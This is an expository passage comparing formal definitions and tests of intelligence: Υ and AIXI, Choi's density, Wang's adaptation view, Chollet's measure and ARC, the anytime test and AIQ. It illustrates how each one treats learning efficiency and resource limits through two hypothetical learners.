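Here $N(S)$ is the number of outputs a system can produce that don't help to predict one another, and $C(S)$ is the length in bits of its program and stored data. A table of the 100 single-digit products takes about 700 bits and has a density of 0.01. The school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits and works for numbers of any length. Its density is about 0.8 for hundred-digit numbers and keeps rising as the numbers get longer. Choi says such a system knows its subject, while a table only memorises. He puts the density of a Block-style table for 100-word conversations at about $10^{-400}$.

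He answers that the charge assumes there is a "real" intelligence that the formula misses, although nobody has agreed on a definition. He argues that his formula measures intelligence if intelligence is a natural kind, a category that exists in nature as gold does, and otherwise still measures a real physical quantity that helps to explain things.

The second half of this answer is reasonable, and Legg and Hutter could say something similar about performance. The first half assumes what Choi needs to prove. People could mistake other metals for gold long before chemists defined it, so it's possible to be wrong about what something is even without an agreed definition. Someone could use the same answer to defend formulas that contradict each other. A huge table of AIXI's actions scores almost as high as possible on Υ and almost zero on Choi's density, so the two formulas can't both measure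 the same natural kind.

Choi regards density and Υ as complementary: density measures knowing, and Υ measures understanding, which he takes to be the capacity to find a suitable method for each new environment. But then the table would rank near the top for understanding, although it never looks for a method. His own formula has the opposite fault, because it doesn't require the outputs to be correct. He concedes that pure noise technically passes his test for knowing, and he has to add correctness separately. Most teachers would mark a student down for memorising the answers or for giving original but wrong ones.

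## Definitions that count limited resources and learning efficiency

Two hypothetical programs, Quick and Slow, learn the same puzzle game. After practice, each solves 90% of puzzles it has never seen, but Quick practised on 10 puzzles and Slow on 10,000. Many people would call Quick more intelligent because it needed less practice. Legg and Hutter's Υ, a weighted sum of an agent's rewards over all computable environments, may show no difference between them.

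If the programs practice before the test, both get the same reward from this game. If practice is part of the test, the result depends on when the game gives rewards. Suppose neither program gets any reward until it has learned. If round $k$ offers at most $1/(k(k+1))$, Quick gets about 0.08 in total and Slow about 0.0001. If all the reward comes after round 10,000, both get 0.9. Υ never penalizes an agent for using computing time or memory, because the environment waits for each action however long the agent takes.

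AIXI has unlimited computation, so it faces no penalty for how long it takes to choose an action. Some critics hold that intelligence is the ability to cope with limited resources, which would make AIXI a poor model of it.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By "insufficient" he means that the system meets three conditions. It is finite, so its speed and memory stay roughly constant. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, so it must accept tasks even when their content is unfamiliar or contradicts its beliefs. Limited resources alone don't meet these conditions. For example, a pocket calculator fails them because its memory, though small, is enough for every sum it accepts.

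Wang counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation even if it fails. A driver who has found a bridge clear every morning is adapting by taking it again, even on the day it turns out to be closed. Wang sees the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", like an animal's instinct or a conventional program. Such an ability can work better than intelligence in a world that hardly changes.

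AIXI fails Wang's definition of intelligence because it has time to consider everything. Wang observes that people don't usually think it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which is "basically what AIXI does". He is right about ordinary usage, since people wouldn't usually admire someone for solving a crossword by trying every combination of letters. He considers Legg and Hutter's definition different from his own, but doesn't call it wrong.

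Under his definition, whether Quick and Slow are intelligent depends on whether they are still learning. A program that has stopped learning and now applies a fixed skill is doing ordinary computation. If both still adjust to new puzzles under time pressure, both are intelligent, but Wang offers no formula for how much. An agent that adapts sensibly but always fails would also count as intelligent. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts.

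### Turning experience into skill

The AI researcher François Chollet does offer a formula. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates skill from the process that produces it. A network trained to play one game has skill, while any intelligence belongs to the procedure that trained it. Developers can "buy" skill with unlimited data or built-in knowledge, so his measure divides by both:

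$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

- $T$ is a task, and the average covers all the tasks in a chosen scope.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value someone places on solving it.
- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice, and $\Pr(C)$ is its probability. The sum includes only courses after which the system solves the task, so a learner that sometimes fails loses credit.
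- $GD$ is generalisation difficulty. Take the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice. $GD$ is the share of the real solution that this program and the untrained system together leave unexplained.
- $P$, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contained before practice.
- $E$, for experience, is the relevant new information that practice offered, relative to the length of the solution. Information counts again each time it appears until the system has absorbed it.

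Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with labelled points on a line. The point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". A very short program that outputs "true" only for numbers above zero fits both, but it mislabels a new point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that a system which always picks the simplest program consistent with the data can't handle real novelty. This doesn't apply directly to Solomonoff induction, which keeps the longer programs too.

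Suppose Quick and Slow both start with 20% of the solution, each practice puzzle can offer another 8%, and $GD$ is the same for both. Quick absorbs everything from its 10 puzzles, so its $P+E$ is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. If Slow barely learns from each puzzle, and all 10,000 keep offering it another 8%, its $P+E$ is about 800 and Quick scores about 800 times higher. If only 100 of Slow's puzzles offer anything new, Quick scores about 8 times higher. If only 10 do and the rest are noise, the two tie. Slow's extra practice therefore lowers its score only to the extent that the extra puzzles offer something new.

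The formula ignores computing time, so Slow could tie with Quick even if it took a year on each puzzle. Chollet notes that the formula could also penalize time, computation, energy and risk. The formula also treats the learner as a program, but no program can compute AIXI, so AIXI gets no score.

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test based on these ideas. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule and produce the missing grid for a new case. The original version had 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks, 200 of them private. ARC assumes only knowledge that Chollet thinks humans have from birth, about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The score is the share of tasks solved, not a value of $I$. ARC limits the practice it provides but doesn't measure what a system learned elsewhere, and Chollet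 says systems with much richer prior knowledge shouldn't take such a test.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that all of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet himself doesn't present his definition as the only true one.

### A test against the clock

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, stayed closer to Υ. They wanted an "anytime" test for any person, animal or machine. An examiner could stop it at any moment and still get a rough score. They argue that ignoring time makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, since exhaustive search would then be good enough. They acknowledge the opposing view that speed and intelligence are separate, which is based on the observation that less intelligent agents seem unable to solve many hard problems however long they have.

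They made four changes to Υ:

- An environment's complexity is the length of its program plus the logarithm of its slowest response time, up to a set number of rounds. This makes complexity computable.
- The agent's actions must always be able to affect its later rewards. An environment that pays the same whatever happens can't tell agents apart.
- Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average 0.
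- The score uses the average reward per round. Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward tends to put most of it in the first rounds, which favours hasty agents.

The test then adapts to the agent:

1. Choose an environment that the agent hasn't seen, starting at complexity 1.
2. Let the agent act until its time is up, starting with one microsecond, and record its average reward.
3. Raise or lower the complexity by half that reward, as a proportion. An average of 0.6 raises a complexity of 10 to 13.
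4. Increase the time by half and return to step 1.

The score is the average over all the environments so far. Another rule prevents agents from making a few lucky moves and then stopping. If an agent makes ten moves in the first second of a ten-second slot and then stops, only its first move counts.

Suppose that Quick and Slow both make 100 moves a second, and that Quick needs 10 moves to learn each new environment while Slow needs 10,000. The slots become long enough for Quick after about a quarter of a second of testing, and for Slow after about four minutes. A one-minute test would therefore show Quick learning and Slow acting at random. But if Slow moved a thousand times faster, the two would get about the same score. The anytime test penalizes agents for the time they take to learn, while Chollet's formula penalizes them for the information they use, so the two measures can rank the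 same agents differently.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give only rough expectations of how various agents would score. In 2011 they and several colleagues tried a related test in small environments with three, six or nine states. Legg and Joel Veness report that people did no better than Q-learning, a simple program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each state. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. If so, the choice of environments affected the result more than the treatment of time did.

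### A bounded AIXI and a sampled Υ

AIXItl is a computable relative of AIXI that limits each candidate program to $l$ bits and $t$ steps per round. It uses only programs whose reward estimates are provably not too high. It searches for the proofs once, at the start, then runs all the proven programs in every round and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the limits that has such a proof.

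There can be $2^l$ programs, so each round takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, on top of the initial search for proofs. If the programs have up to 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, and each runs for a microsecond, choosing one action takes about 40 million billion years. AIXItl also exceeds the $t$-step limit placed on its rivals by a factor of about $2^l$. The theorem shows that AIXI has a computable counterpart, but not that this counterpart makes the best use of limited time.

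Legg and Veness approximated Υ itself in 2011 and named the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight instructions, after adding a ninth that produces random symbols. Each program served as an environment with rewards from −100 to 100. Short programs come up more often, as in Solomonoff's prior, so this sampling supplies Υ's weights without requiring anyone to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. They discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also ran each program a second time with its rewards reversed, which gives a random agent an expected score of zero.

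They tested most agents on 10,000 samples. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as they expected. A program that tracked only the average reward of each action beat random choice, three versions of Q-learning did better, and MC-AIXI, the approximation of AIXI that Veness had helped to build, came first. MC-AIXI did not lead in shorter trials because it learned slowly. Letting it search more futures before each action raised its score.

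Slow learning during a trial therefore lowers an agent's AIQ score. If Quick and Slow earned nothing while learning and 90 points a round afterwards, Quick would average almost 90 over 100,000 rounds and Slow 81. Over 10,000 rounds, Slow would average zero. But AIQ doesn't lower an agent's score for using more computation, and MC-AIXI used far more than the other agents. The limit of 1,000 steps applied only to the environments.

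*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) suggests restating Υ with the Speed Prior, which gives less weight to environments that take longer to compute. This too would make the measure easier to calculate but would not reward agents for thinking efficiently.

### Whether limits can wait

Legg and Hutter argue that adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real agent has limits anyway, these already affect how well it does, so the definition doesn't need to include them. But if someone finds a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. "Normally," they write in a passage that Wang quotes, "we do not judge the intelligence of something relative to the resources it uses." On this view, AIXI is an upper bound on intelligence, and anyone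 who cares about efficiency can add limits later.

Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, at least implicitly. The first half of Legg and Hutter's argument also works only if slowness puts the agent at a disadvantage. In Υ it doesn't, because the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that the formula could account for time by treating delay as a "no action" move while the environment keeps changing. But someone would then have to choose the length of a round, which could be anything from a nanosecond to a thousand years.

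A deeper objection to adding limits later is that the best agent under limits may look nothing like the best agent without them. Suppose a driver has to visit 50 towns and return home by a short route. With unlimited time, the best method is to compare all of the roughly $3 \times 10^{62}$ round trips. A computer that checks a billion random trips per second gets through 60 billion in a minute, and the best of these will almost certainly be much longer than the trip found by always driving to the nearest unvisited town. A shortened version of the exhaustive search is therefore a poor method for a driver with one minute to plan. AIXItl has the same fault, since it keeps AIXI's exhaustive search and only caps the length and running time of the programs.

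The objection counts against AIXI as a guide to design more than against Υ as a score. Wang discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality, which means behaving as successfully as the available information and computing power allow. One can combine this idea with Υ by considering only programs that run on a given computer within a given time and finding the one that scores highest. That program might use rules of thumb that AIXI never needs, and the route problem could still be scored by total distance. Wang doesn't accept bounded optimality as a full substitute for his own definition because it selects the best program from a given set, while he wants a system that assembles a new way of solving each problem under unpredictable time pressure.

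### What someone still has to choose

The rival definitions avoid some of Υ's problems. The trick that made "do nothing" look intelligent used an environment that gives no reward ever again after one forbidden action. The anytime test excludes that environment because it requires the agent's later actions to still affect its rewards. But it can admit a milder trap, in which rewards after the forbidden action range from −0.01 to 0.01, so that choices still matter slightly and a random agent still averages 0. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention that one could require a minimum difference in rewards, which would exclude this trap too, but someone would have to choose the minimum.

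Their test still needs a reference machine to generate environments, but they expect the choice of machine to matter less as the test gets longer. Legg and Veness found the same ranking after minor changes to their version of BF, such as a different number of symbols, but they describe their work as a single data point about reference machines.

Chollet also assumes a fixed universal machine. His formula uses ratios, which the constant in the invariance theorem can change greatly when solutions are short. If a solution has 200 bits and practice leaves 50 unexplained, $GD$ is 0.25. On a machine that adds 100 bits to both numbers, it is 0.5. The choice of tasks and their values is openly subjective. Chollet ties it to human life and rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of a single scale for all intelligence: "An anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary." Examiners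 who value different tasks can therefore disagree about rankings, as can examiners who use different machines under Υ.

Wang doesn't calculate a score, so he needs neither a reference machine nor weights. Anyone using his definition to rank two adaptive systems would first have to choose tasks and deadlines.

Recent proposals disagree about whether efficiency belongs in the definition of intelligence. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) includes limits on energy, time and memory in its definition, and requires a system to acquire and compress internal structure that improves prediction and control. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, treats Chollet's efficiency as a separate dimension. Ng calls a system intelligent about a concept if, given examples, it can produce new ones that a chosen set of judges can't distinguish from the originals. Under this definition, systems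 that memorise or have stopped learning can count as intelligent.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses Carnap's criteria to compare six kinds of definition, including those based on reward, adaptation and learning efficiency. Chen prefers a definition based on prediction and adds to it the ability to benefit from its predictions. Choi's intelligence density counts a system's stored program and data but leaves out working memory.

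| Proposal | Quick compared with Slow | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence as Useful Structure* | Quick is ahead if its learning also used less time, energy or memory | Which structure is useful, and in which environments |
| Ng | Equal, if the judges can't separate their answers from correct ones | The concepts and the judges |
| Chen | Equal, if they now predict equally well and benefit equally | Which predictions and benefits count |
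| Choi | Equal, if their finished programs and data have the same length | The domain and the level of description |

A definition that counts resources must specify which ones count and how to compare them, which Υ doesn't have to do. Chen warns that even "memory" means different things for people and machines, since nobody can add more memory to a person. Experience is no easier to compare. A child trying the puzzle game for the first time already has knowledge of objects and small numbers that Chollet attributes to evolution, while a program may have to learn it from data. If Slow spent 9,990 of its puzzles learning what a child knows from birth, whether it is a worse learner than the child depends on whether the child's inherited knowledge counts. Chollet counts it as part of $P$, but he thinks measuring prior knowledge in full is impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems that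 start with similar knowledge.
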